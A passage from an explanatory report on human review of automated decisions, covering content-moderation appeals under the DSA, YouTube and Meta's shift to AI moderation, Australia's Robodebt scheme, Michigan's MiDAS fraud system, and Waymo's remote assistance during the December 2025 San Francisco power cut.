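In another 7,378 cases, or 72% of its decisions, the Centre found for the user by default because the platform had not sent the content in time. The user formally wins such a case, but no independent reviewer has seen the post. Platforms supplied content least often in disputes over account suspensions, doing so in fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible cases.

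The Centre's decisions also aren't binding, and they took 65 days on average. In December 2025, a Czech photographer complained about the removal of a nude photograph, blurred as Facebook's rules required, and got it back in March 2026. That delay is tolerable for an art photograph, but it would make a post about an election worthless.

Random sampling can measure moderation errors without relying on complaints. Staff draw removed posts at random, judge each one afresh, and use the share of mistakes to estimate the error rate for all removals. To find out what the machine missed, they can sample views of content that is still up, which gives widely seen posts more weight. The share of views that are of violating content is called prevalence. Meta estimated that bullying posts made up 0.07–0.08% of viewed content on Facebook in early 2025, up from 0.06–0.07%, according to TechRound. To estimate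 a prevalence of 0.07% to within 0.01 percentage points, with 95% confidence, reviewers would have to judge about 270,000 views. At thirty seconds each, that would take about 2,240 hours.

### YouTube without most of its reviewers

In March 2020 the pandemic forced YouTube to send home many of the reviewers who checked videos flagged by its automated systems. Those reviewers normally cleared millions of flagged videos every quarter, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19*. YouTube chose to let the systems remove more videos without review, rather than limit enforcement to what the remaining staff could review and leave more harmful videos up. It deliberately accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

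YouTube removed 6.1 million videos in the first quarter and 11.4 million in the second, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause* (2020). This was an increase of 87%, though YouTube called it "more than double". International Business Times' *YouTube Escalates Automated Content Moderation, Bans Thousands Of Innocent Videos* reports that users appealed about 325,000 of the second quarter's removals, and Search Engine Journal reports that YouTube reinstated about 160,000 videos.

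| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | About half as many as in the next quarter | About 325,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Share of all removals reversed | About 0.7% | About 1.4% |

The last row is a lower limit on the error rate, since 97% of removals drew no appeal. The true rate was probably a good deal higher, because reviewers had been clearing millions of flagged videos a quarter before most of that checking stopped, and appeals restored only 160,000. The figures can't separate the effect of having fewer reviewers from the effect of broader enforcement, because YouTube made both changes together.

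To soften the effect on users, YouTube mostly withheld strikes, the penalties that can lead to a ban, when no person had reviewed the video, and it moved extra staff to appeals. By September 2020 it was bringing reviewers back. Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, defended the earlier choice as protecting users but said that people were needed for more nuanced decisions on subjects such as hate speech, harassment and medical misinformation, according to Tubefilter. Machines continued to make most removals, and YouTube assigned the returning reviewers to the areas where it thought they would help most.

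### The replacement of contract reviewers

YouTube's reviewers left because of an emergency, but other platforms chose to cut theirs in 2025 and 2026. Elton reports that TikTok announced plans in August 2025 to lay off hundreds of moderators in London. In July 2026 it cut more trust and safety jobs in several countries, reportedly including about 300 in Dublin. Lo notes in *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* that the company did not attribute these cuts to AI.

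In May 2025 Meta claimed that language models were starting to outperform people "for select policy areas", according to WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*. In March 2026 it announced that it would rely less on outside firms. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of them. Meta (2026) promised to deploy the new AI systems only once they consistently did better than its existing methods. It said people would still play a key part in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

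By June, Meta was already using AI for half of its content review, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*. That title applies the 90% to staff, but The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* gives it as the share of review requests that language models would handle for some types of content by the end of the year. That share could reach 90% without an equal cut in staff.

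Meta reports that in early tests, its systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. In later tests across its policies, they made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. Meta has not explained how it ran these tests, what it counted as a mistake or which languages it covered, and nobody has independently verified the results, as Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) points out.

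An average can also improve while results get worse for some users. Suppose people make mistakes equally often in every language. If AI reduces mistakes by 20% in the languages that account for nine-tenths of decisions, and increases them by 50% in the rest, total mistakes fall by 0.9 × 20% − 0.1 × 50% = 13%. Both Meta's figure and a complaint from speakers of a smaller language could then be true.

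Meta employees told the Guardian anonymously in November 2026 that Meta's moderation systems often removed harmless posts and misunderstood context, especially outside English (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Some teams had only half or two-thirds of their former staff, and users found it harder to reach anyone who could reverse a mistake. A monitoring group, Repro Uncensored, documented 514 cases of alleged censorship on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026. But neither the employees' accounts nor the complaints give an error rate, and some of the removals may have been correct.

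The available evidence is therefore not enough to tell whether Meta's moderation has become better or worse. It does give a reason to keep some human review even if the models are better on average. Meta trained the models partly on human reviewers' decisions in appeals, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. With fewer reviewers, the company would have fewer new human decisions to use for training the next model or noticing that the current one had gone wrong.

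### What appeals miss and samples find

Appeal statistics are a poor guide to the number of mistakes. Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts and 5% of the removals are wrong. Users appeal 10% of the 50,000 wrongful removals and 1% of the other 950,000, which makes 5,000 and 9,500 appeals respectively. If reviewers decide every appeal correctly, 5,000 of the 14,500 succeed, or about 34%, although only 5% of the removals were wrong.

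That success rate is about seven times the real error rate. Successful appeals make up only 0.5% of all removals, a tenth of the real error rate, and 45,000 people never get their posts back. The table shows how the success rate changes with people's willingness to appeal.

| Removals that are wrong | Wrongly removed users who appeal | Other users who appeal | Success rate of appeals | Mistakes corrected |
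|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 1% | 34% | 5,000 of 50,000 |
| 10% | 5% | 1% | 36% | 5,000 of 100,000 |
| 5% | 10% | 5% | 10% | 5,000 of 50,000 |

In the second row, the machine makes twice as many mistakes, but the success rate of appeals hardly changes because a smaller share of the people affected appeal. A platform could produce the same result by hiding the appeal button. In the third row, the machine is no worse than in the first, but the success rate drops to 10% because more people appeal without good reason. The 30% success rate of appeals under the DSA is likewise consistent with either a low or a high error rate.

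The table omits harmful posts that the machine left up. If the machine caught 52% of the posts that broke the rules, the recall Facebook reported, its 950,000 correct removals would leave about 877,000 others up. Users would report some of them, but many harmful posts circulate among people who like them.

A small random sample is enough to estimate how often automated removals are wrong. If 5% of removals are mistakes, reviewers who check 2,000 chosen at random should find about 100, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 6%. At thirty seconds each, the work takes about 17 hours. But if the reviewers misjudge 3% of the correct removals as mistakes and overlook a tenth of the real mistakes, they will report an error rate of 7.35% instead of 5%. Having two people judge each post independently, with a third to settle disagreements, would reduce these errors.

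Reviewing the same sample restores at most 100 posts. Finding all 50,000 wrongly removed posts would require reviewing the full million, which would take 8,333 hours at thirty seconds each. A sample can still help people whose posts are not in it if the mistakes have a common cause. Suppose one rule, say on the sale of restricted goods, accounts for a tenth of the removals but 60 of the 100 mistakes. About 30% of removals under that rule are then wrong. Reviewing all 100,000 of them would take about 830 hours and restore some 30,000 posts, six times as many as the appeals did. This only works if the platform acts on what the sample shows, and people whose posts were removed because of isolated errors still have to appeal.

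### A person's part in deciding complaints

The DSA does not require a person to approve a removal beforehand, but Article 20 requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints and bars platforms from making those decisions solely by automated means. Other laws restrict automated decisions about individuals more generally, while this rule applies specifically to decisions on complaints.

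The rule protects users because the machine is most likely to have been wrong in the cases they complain about. In the example above, it was wrong in 5% of all removals but 34% of those that users appealed. If the same machine decided the appeals and repeated its first answers, it would be wrong in 34% of them. A reviewer who misjudged 15% would do much better, even if that reviewer were less accurate than the machine over all posts. Meta's claim that its models make fewer mistakes than people on average therefore doesn't justify letting them decide complaints alone. The user can also explain a joke or a local expression that the machine misinterpreted. Reviewing appeals also uses staff time efficiently, since an hour spent on them uncovers about seven times as many mistakes as an hour spent on random removals.

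Critics can reply that the rule only moves the staffing problem to the appeals stage. When YouTube's machines removed more videos in 2020, appeals doubled and the company had to find more people to review them. The 165 million appeals under the DSA amount to about 226,000 a day. At five minutes each, platforms would need about 2,900 reviewers at work every day. At thirty seconds each, they would need only about 290, but few people can weigh a user's explanation that quickly. A platform may also be able to meet the requirement to "supervise" by having a machine draft the answers and a tired employee approve them in batches. According to Infobae, the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation, recommended in June 2026 that people review the difficult appeals, which suggests that it was not satisfied with how Meta handled them.

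Appeals still need staff, but even at five minutes each, they would need only about a ninth as many reviewers as a thirty-second check of every decision in the database. Large platforms could therefore afford the rule, at least while few users appeal. They would also have a reason to keep appeals rare, since each one takes staff time. Regulators could counter this by requiring platforms to publish the error rate from a random sample beside the number of successful appeals. If the sample indicated 50,000 wrong removals and appeals had corrected 5,000, the platform would have to account for the other 45,000.

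## Automated welfare debts in Australia

Robodebt was an Australian scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019. It relied on welfare recipients to correct an automated system's mistakes and treated their silence as agreement, so people who didn't answer a letter about old wages could end up owing the government thousands of dollars. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses to give evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. This section relies mainly on the report's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023).

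### From 20,000 checks a year to 20,000 letters a week

Australian law bases income support on what a person earns each fortnight, so that help arrives when they need it. Recipients reported their earnings to the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits. Employers reported wages to the tax office, often only as a total for the year. For years, the department had compared the two sets of figures. A mismatch could mean someone had under-reported their income, but it did not prove that they had been overpaid.

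Before Robodebt, officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file and contacted the recipient. If that did not explain the discrepancy, the officer required the employer to provide more detailed pay records. The department could raise a debt only after these steps. This was a human-in-the-loop design in which the reviewer had the power to obtain missing evidence.

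The department had far more mismatches than its officers could review. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report by Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, quotes an internal email from November 2014. According to the email, 260,000 people had mismatches for one financial year, and the department could afford about 30,000 reviews. Officials proposed to pursue 866,857 mismatches from three earlier years, which would have taken 29 years at 30,000 a year. They expected gross savings of A$1.2 billion, or about A$1,400 per case.

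In May 2015 the government adopted the scheme as part of a package meant to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The department fully launched the online version in September 2016, after pilots whose last stage involved about 1,000 people. It then sent 20,000 letters a week, which matched the number of files its officers had previously reviewed in a year.

### How averaging created false debts

The system spread a person's wages evenly over the period the employer had reported, often the whole financial year. Over a full year, someone who earned A$15,000 in ten fortnights and nothing in the other sixteen would be treated as earning A$577 in each of the 26. The table shows the effect under simplified rules, in which the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100.

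| | Each of 10 fortnights with work | Each of 16 fortnights without work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$1,500 | A$0 |
| Benefit correctly paid | A$0 | A$500 |
| Income after averaging | A$577 | A$577 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | A$262 | A$262 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | A$238 |

This person reported everything correctly and owes nothing. But the system calculates an overpayment for each of the sixteen fortnights without work, for a total of about A$3,800. The department's 10% penalty brings the debt to about A$4,200.

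Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits have irregular work. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the department's 2014 analysis found that averaging increased debts by 13% overall. Errors for individuals can be much larger than this overall figure, which combines people with steady wages and people whose whole debt is false.

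Officials knew about the problem before the scheme began. In November 2014 a policy adviser at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging was not consistent with the law and that nobody could defend such debts in court. The department's lawyers gave similar but more cautious advice in December. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging, and stated that the department would not change how it assessed income.

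### Recipients as exception handlers

The letters told people to go online and confirm or correct the wages their employer had reported. The system averaged the wages and raised a debt if people did not respond, could not provide details that explained the mismatch, or agreed with the total. The person in the example could truthfully confirm that they had earned A$15,000 that year, with no warning on the screen that the system would use that answer to produce the false debt.

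Under Robodebt, the department therefore handled exceptions by passing them to recipients, who were poorly placed to resolve them. Some of the wages were five years old, but the department's website had told people to keep their payslips for six months. Some employers had closed or would not help. The department wrote to former recipients at old addresses, and left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online. Many recipients lacked the equipment and skills to do so.

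In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the Commission concluded that if the contact rate stayed the same in the full scheme, 60% of reviews would produce probably inaccurate debts. The actual share was higher. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

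The letters in effect gave recipients time to veto the automated decision, but many did not know they could, and those who knew often lacked the evidence to do so. The department also had a safe fallback, since waiting would only have delayed collecting some money. When a recipient did not respond, the department could have asked the employer, as it had done before, or taken no action.

Staff could not easily correct the mistakes either. In January 2017 a whistle-blower from Centrelink, the department's benefits service, alleged that officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence that recipients or employers had already provided. The minister's office dismissed the claims as incorrect, but the department then introduced a manual check. The Commission took this as tacit confirmation that some of the concerns were valid.

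### The end of the scheme and the compensation

Newspapers and welfare groups were reporting false debts within months of the full launch, but the scheme continued for almost three years. Recipients could appeal to a tribunal, and several tribunal members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. They had found the common cause of the errors, but the department corrected only those individual cases and did not use the finding to help people who had not appealed. It could ignore the rulings quietly because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions.

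The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, looked into the scheme in early 2017. Officials misled his office about the earlier legal advice, and he reported that the system's debts were accurate based on the available information. In August 2018 a law firm told the Department of Social Services in a draft opinion that the averaging was not permissible, but the department did not have the opinion finalised.

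The scheme ended after two recipients took their cases to the Federal Court. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaged wages could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person's income had been steady. In November the government stopped raising debts on averages alone and settled the second case with a court declaration to the same effect. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.751 billion of debts.

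The department took repayments out of people's benefits and tax refunds, and sent debt collectors to people who had never heard of the debt. Recipients described stress, shame and families struggling to pay for basics. The inquiry linked at least three suicides to the scheme, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*.

A class action settled in 2020 added A$112 million in compensation, an average of A$280 each for about 400,000 people. According to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*, 54% received less than A$300 and a quarter received less than A$50. The claimants reopened the case when the Commission uncovered new evidence. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to court approval. TRT World reported that this would bring repayments and compensation to A$2.4 billion.

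In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by intentionally misleading colleagues who were preparing the 2015 proposal and the other by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people the Royal Commission had referred to it. It did not refer the two officials for prosecution, because there was not enough admissible evidence to prove an offence.

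### Michigan's fraud system

The US state of Michigan had made a similar mistake with unemployment benefits. From October 2013 to August 2015, its Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decided whether claimants had committed fraud, often with no human involvement. People it wrongly accused had to repay benefits and pay heavy penalties.

The most commonly quoted error rates for MiDAS are above 90%, but they come from selected cases. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) attributes a figure of 92% to the state auditor, based on appeals, which are a biased sample of errors. The 93% figure in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) comes from the state's review of some of the cases.

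The unemployment agency finished a fuller review in August 2017, which is a better guide. It covered 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. According to SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*, the agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 findings in cases the computer had referred to an investigator. The agency was judging its own work, but it had little reason to exaggerate its mistakes.

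Human involvement may have prevented many errors, though the two groups of cases may also have differed in other ways. Even so, 44% is a terrible reversal rate for fraud findings that an investigator has examined. Part of the reason may be that investigators followed the same faulty method as the computer, accepting average wages as evidence and so confirming the same false accusations. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of the reversals in cases with some staff involvement to the averaging of quarterly wages.

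Since August 2015, trained staff have decided every fraud case, contacting the claimant or employer when they need more information. The agency refunded US$20.8 million after its review. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports that a court approved a separate US$20 million settlement in January 2024, shared by about 3,000 people.

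### Whether full automation was necessary

The Australian department argued that manual reviews took a lot of work and that it had too few staff to examine most mismatches, some of which must have been real overpayments. Officials also expected the online system to spare employers and recipients some paperwork. Recipients would be able to correct the figures, and one official told the Royal Commission that those consulted thought internal reviews and appeals effectively mitigated the risk of inaccurate debts. When critics later objected to averaging, the department replied that it was a last resort for people who had not provided better information.

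The government could not have made the promised savings if staff had reviewed every file manually. If each review cost A$500 (an invented figure), reviewing all 866,857 files would have cost A$433 million, more than a third of the gross savings the department expected.

But the promised savings were doubtful. The Commission noted that the roughly 20,000 files officers had already reviewed for each year had probably yielded most of the money. If the remaining files contained an average overpayment of A$300 instead of A$1,400, a review costing A$500 would lose A$200. In that case, manually reviewing every file would fail the value condition as well as the staffing condition.

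The cost of human review is a reason for a smaller programme. At A$500 per review, a file with a 50% chance of an overpayment of A$2,000 is worth reviewing, because the expected recovery is A$1,000. If the file instead has a 20% chance of an overpayment of A$1,000, the expected recovery is only A$200, less than the cost of the review. The department could have used its computers to rank the files, then had officers review them in order until the expected recovery fell below the cost of a review. It could also have automated its requests to employers.

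Income averaging shifted the work of checking the weaker files to recipients, without making those files worth pursuing. If each of 866,857 people spent five hours looking for old payslips, the total would be 4.3 million hours, or about a year's work for 2,500 full-time employees. The department's estimate of savings would not include any of that time.

The Commission rejected the "last resort" argument because an average is not evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight, even when that person has not replied. It also thought it unreasonable to expect people to prove their earnings from years earlier when nobody had warned them to keep records.

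The department needed automation to search millions of records, but it did not need to raise debts without evidence. Automation also did not eliminate the need for staff, because the online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary workers to deal with enquiries. *Robodebt*, a page by the Greens, an Australian political party, puts the net cost to the government at A$565 million, citing the Commission.

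### Laws on automated decisions

The best-known legal limit on such systems is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the first two exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

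In Europe, a scheme like Robodebt would probably have needed a law to authorise it. Australian officials avoided asking Parliament for such a law, even though colleagues had advised them that the scheme might need one.

Organisations might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off on the machine's result. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score, and the agency argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. National courts still have to decide how much reliance meets that test. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have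 made it.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, override their output and stop them. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, so it is closer to supervisory control than to a human in the loop. Its duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

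Article 14 might not have applied to Robodebt anyway. The Act is aimed at systems that infer how to produce their output, and its preamble excludes those that only carry out rules written by people. Dividing a sum by 26 is such a rule. A law limited to sophisticated systems can leave out simple ones that do as much damage.

Britain has relaxed its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, generally allows organisations to automate significant decisions, with stricter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. A decision counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", so having someone approve it without considering it should not be enough to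 avoid these rules. The change leaves the people affected to find more of the mistakes, because an organisation can usually automate first and involve a person only if someone objects.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. It also said agencies should explain their systems in plain language, provide a clear route to review, and publish their rules so that independent experts could examine them. The government accepted all of the recommendations, at least in principle. From 10 December 2026, a narrower privacy reform passed in 2024 requires organisations to disclose in their privacy policies when they use personal information in automated decisions that could significantly affect people. Disclosure may help people discover that a computer was involved, but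 the reform does not entitle them to a human decision.

### What a right to human review is worth

A right to human review is of little use if an agency has too few reviewers. Suppose that an agency sends 20,000 debt letters a week, a tenth of the recipients ask for a review, and each review takes three hours. The reviews would require 6,000 staff hours a week. If the agency has 100 reviewers who each spend 30 hours a week on reviews, they can complete only 1,000 of the 2,000 weekly requests. After a year, 52,000 people are waiting, and anyone who joins the queue will wait a year for a review.

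If the agency collects the debt during that year, the delay hurts the recipient and costs the agency nothing. If it has to suspend collection, the delay costs it money, which gives it a reason to hire reviewers or send fewer letters. With the same staff, it could send 10,000 letters a week without creating a queue. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that staff not start or continue recovering a debt that is under review or in dispute, unless the law expressly provides otherwise.

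Suspension helps only people who ask for a review. In Michigan, appeals resolved 4,955 fraud cases from the period, while another 62,784 were not appealed, according to Michigan Public (2017). About 44,000 of the unappealed findings were wrong, and they stood until the agency checked them itself. A rule that the agency must obtain actual pay records before accusing anyone would have protected these people without requiring them to do anything.

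## Driverless taxis that ask people for help

Robodebt left the difficult cases to people who had no training and often no evidence. Companies that run driverless vehicles pay trained staff to deal with such cases. When a vehicle meets something unclear, it sends a question to a person in an office, perhaps on another continent. As with deferral in breast screening, the system has to identify which cases are uncertain. The answer has to come much faster than in screening, where a mammogram can wait for days, because a waiting taxi may be blocking a junction.

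The industry calls these people remote assistants, and most of them cannot steer, brake or accelerate the vehicle. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks act on an assistant's suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do it. Waymo, the leading US operator of driverless taxis, has a similar arrangement and has published enough figures for a rough estimate of how many questions its staff can answer.

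### From question to answer

Waymo described the process in its letter to Senator Edward Markey, who was investigating the industry's use of remote staff. When a car encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a specific question to a shared pool of agents. A program passes the question to a free agent certified for that type of request. The agent answers, or suggests a path around an obstacle, and returns to the pool. The car checks the suggestion against its current sensor data and can follow, delay or reject it. In one example Waymo published, a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it.

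Agents don't watch the cars between requests. Some questions are simple, such as whether a passenger has left the cabin clean. A more experienced team in the United States deals with collisions, police officers and towing. The cars also ask for advice when they could continue without it, and Waymo says the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (17 February 2026) reported that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. The fleet drove over 4 million miles a week. About half of the agents worked in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines. Signals took a median of about 150 milliseconds to travel one way to the US centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad.

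Getting an answer takes longer than transmitting the signal, because the agent has to look at the scene and decide. Waymo said the average time from request to answer was "a matter of seconds". If that means five seconds, a car travelling at 35 mph covers 78 metres before the answer arrives.

Even a much faster agent could not prevent most collisions. Suppose a child runs into the road 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 35 mph. If the car brakes immediately at 7 m/s², it stops in about 17.5 metres. Suppose instead that the car relies on an agent in Michigan, who is already watching and presses a brake button within a quarter of a second. The picture takes 150 milliseconds to reach the agent and the command takes another 150 to return, so the total delay is 0.55 seconds and the car travels 8.6 metres before it starts to brake. It needs about 26 metres to stop and hits the child. The car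 therefore has to avoid collisions by itself, and Waymo does not use remote assistance to avoid them.

The rule that staff only advise has small exceptions. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, though by February 2026 nobody had used it outside training. Tesla told Markey that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

### How many agents a fleet needs

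The staffing condition is much easier to meet when people answer only the questions that the cars send. Waymo does not publish how many questions its cars send or how long each one takes to answer, so the request rates and answer times below are assumptions.

If an agent spends 30 seconds on each request, 70 agents can handle 70 × 120 = 8,400 requests an hour. If each of the 3,000 cars asks for help once an hour, the requests use 36% of that capacity. On average, 25 of the 70 agents are busy.

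The spare capacity is large because all the cars share the same agents. When requests arrive independently, the number of busy agents typically varies by about 5, the square root of its average, so it would almost never reach 70. If each agent instead looked after a separate group of 43 cars, each would be busy 36% of the time, and about 36% of requests would have to wait even though most other agents were free.

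Pooling staff only works while the cars' requests for help are independent. A mattress in the road in Phoenix doesn't make a request from a car in Miami more likely. But a power cut, a flood or a software fault can make hundreds of cars request help at once, and then no part of the pool has enough spare staff to help the rest.

Suppose 1,500 cars each request help eight times an hour. After one hour, the agents have answered 8,400 of the 12,000 requests, and 3,600 are still waiting. A new request then waits 3,600/8,400 of an hour, or about 26 minutes.

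This simple calculation assumes that cars keep sending new requests while they wait for earlier answers. If each car instead stops until it gets its answer, it sends no new requests, so the queue can never hold more than 1,500. If each car then drives for seven and a half minutes before it needs help again, the queue settles at a steady length, which depends heavily on how long agents take to answer each request.

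| Time an agent spends on a request | Requests 70 agents can answer in an hour | Time a car stands still for each request | Cars standing still at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 8,400 | 3 minutes | 450 |
| 45 seconds | 5,600 | 9 minutes | 800 |
| 60 seconds | 4,200 | 14 minutes | 975 |

Agents will probably need more time per request in an unusual situation, so the lower rows may be closer to a real emergency. At 30 seconds a request, about 100 agents could keep up with all 12,000 requests an hour. Halving the number of questions would also work, since 6,000 requests an hour would use 71% of the existing capacity. Changing the software is likely to be cheaper than keeping 30 extra people on duty day and night for an event that might happen once a year.

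### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross, but they sometimes ask a human agent to confirm that they may go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new.

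The first signals failed around noon, and for some hours the cars had little trouble. Waymo told the state regulator that from about 5 pm, the cars' requests rose well above their usual volume and agents took longer to answer. A car that had asked for confirmation waited until an agent replied. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the procedure often worked, but the waiting cars added to the congestion on crowded streets. Waymo kept the service running at first so that passengers could reach their destinations. Later it told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in groups.

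Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation (2026) of the California legislature. Some accounts misreport this as more than 1,500 stalled cars. A company spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 pm, so some must have stopped more than once.

If 800 cars had each asked for help eight times an hour, they would have sent 6,400 requests an hour. Seventy agents could have handled that many at 30 seconds per request, as long as the rest of the fleet needed little help. The backlog suggests that the cars asked more often, that answers took longer, or that only some of the agents on duty could answer. Outsiders have not been able to find out which. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that in January a company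 representative declined to tell state officials how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority counted at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve by hand. Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the power cut. The same surge also slowed Waymo's hotline for emergency services, which made it harder to report blocked fire engines. City staff called the hotline 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold.

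Waymo then changed the software. A manager told a city hearing in March that the company can now tell its whole fleet about a regional power cut, so the cars no longer need to ask about dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). One decision by a person replaces thousands of separate answers. This is closer to supervisory control than to help on request, and it should work well in the next power cut. It helps less in an emergency that nobody at Waymo has foreseen, and a mistaken message would affect every car that received it.

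### When every car stops

Stopping is usually a good fallback for one car. Other drivers lose a few seconds going round it, and somebody can fetch it. But if a hundred cars stop in the same district, they can trap one another and the vehicles that come to remove them.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith noticed that some of the stalled taxis in San Francisco were blocking others. Staff may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each request separately. He also suspected that companies have poor methods for sorting and reassigning requests when there are too many, which could make delays longer than the staff shortage alone would.

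Mass stops are also most likely when they do the most harm. An earthquake or a wildfire could stop hundreds of cars just as ambulances and evacuees need the roads. It might also bring down the mobile network, and then extra agents would not help. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised this possibility two days after the power cut, which had disrupted mobile service as well as traffic lights.

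Engineers call the state in which a driverless car should end up after a failure a "minimal risk condition". Smith wants the industry's standard to set a minimum for what counts as one. A car that pulls over safely would pass. He argues that a car which pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, should perhaps lose its classification as level 4, the industry's term for a vehicle that copes without a human driver within set limits. (These levels belong to a separate scale for vehicles, not to Sheridan and Verplank's ten.)

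The alternatives to waiting in a lane have drawbacks of their own when a whole fleet uses them.

| Fallback | One car | Hundreds of cars in one district |
|---|---|---|
| Wait in the lane for an answer | A brief obstruction | Blocked junctions and trapped vehicles |
| Pull over and park | Little harm | Too few safe places to stop |
| Continue under a cautious rule | Little delay | Traffic keeps moving, but any mistake in the rule is repeated across the fleet |
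| Leave the area | Little harm | Works only while the roads out are clear |

Waymo's cars look for a place to pull over if they lose contact with the agents. In San Francisco, many cars were still in contact but kept waiting for an answer. A time limit could end these waits. After a minute without a reply, for example, a car could cross as it would at a four-way stop if its sensors showed a clear gap in traffic, and otherwise move out of the way. The limit would have to depend on the question, because some actions are too dangerous to take without an answer.

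### The Austin school bus

Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals on an undivided road, because children may be crossing. The Austin school district reported several Waymo cars for failing to stop, and in December 2025 Waymo announced a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles.

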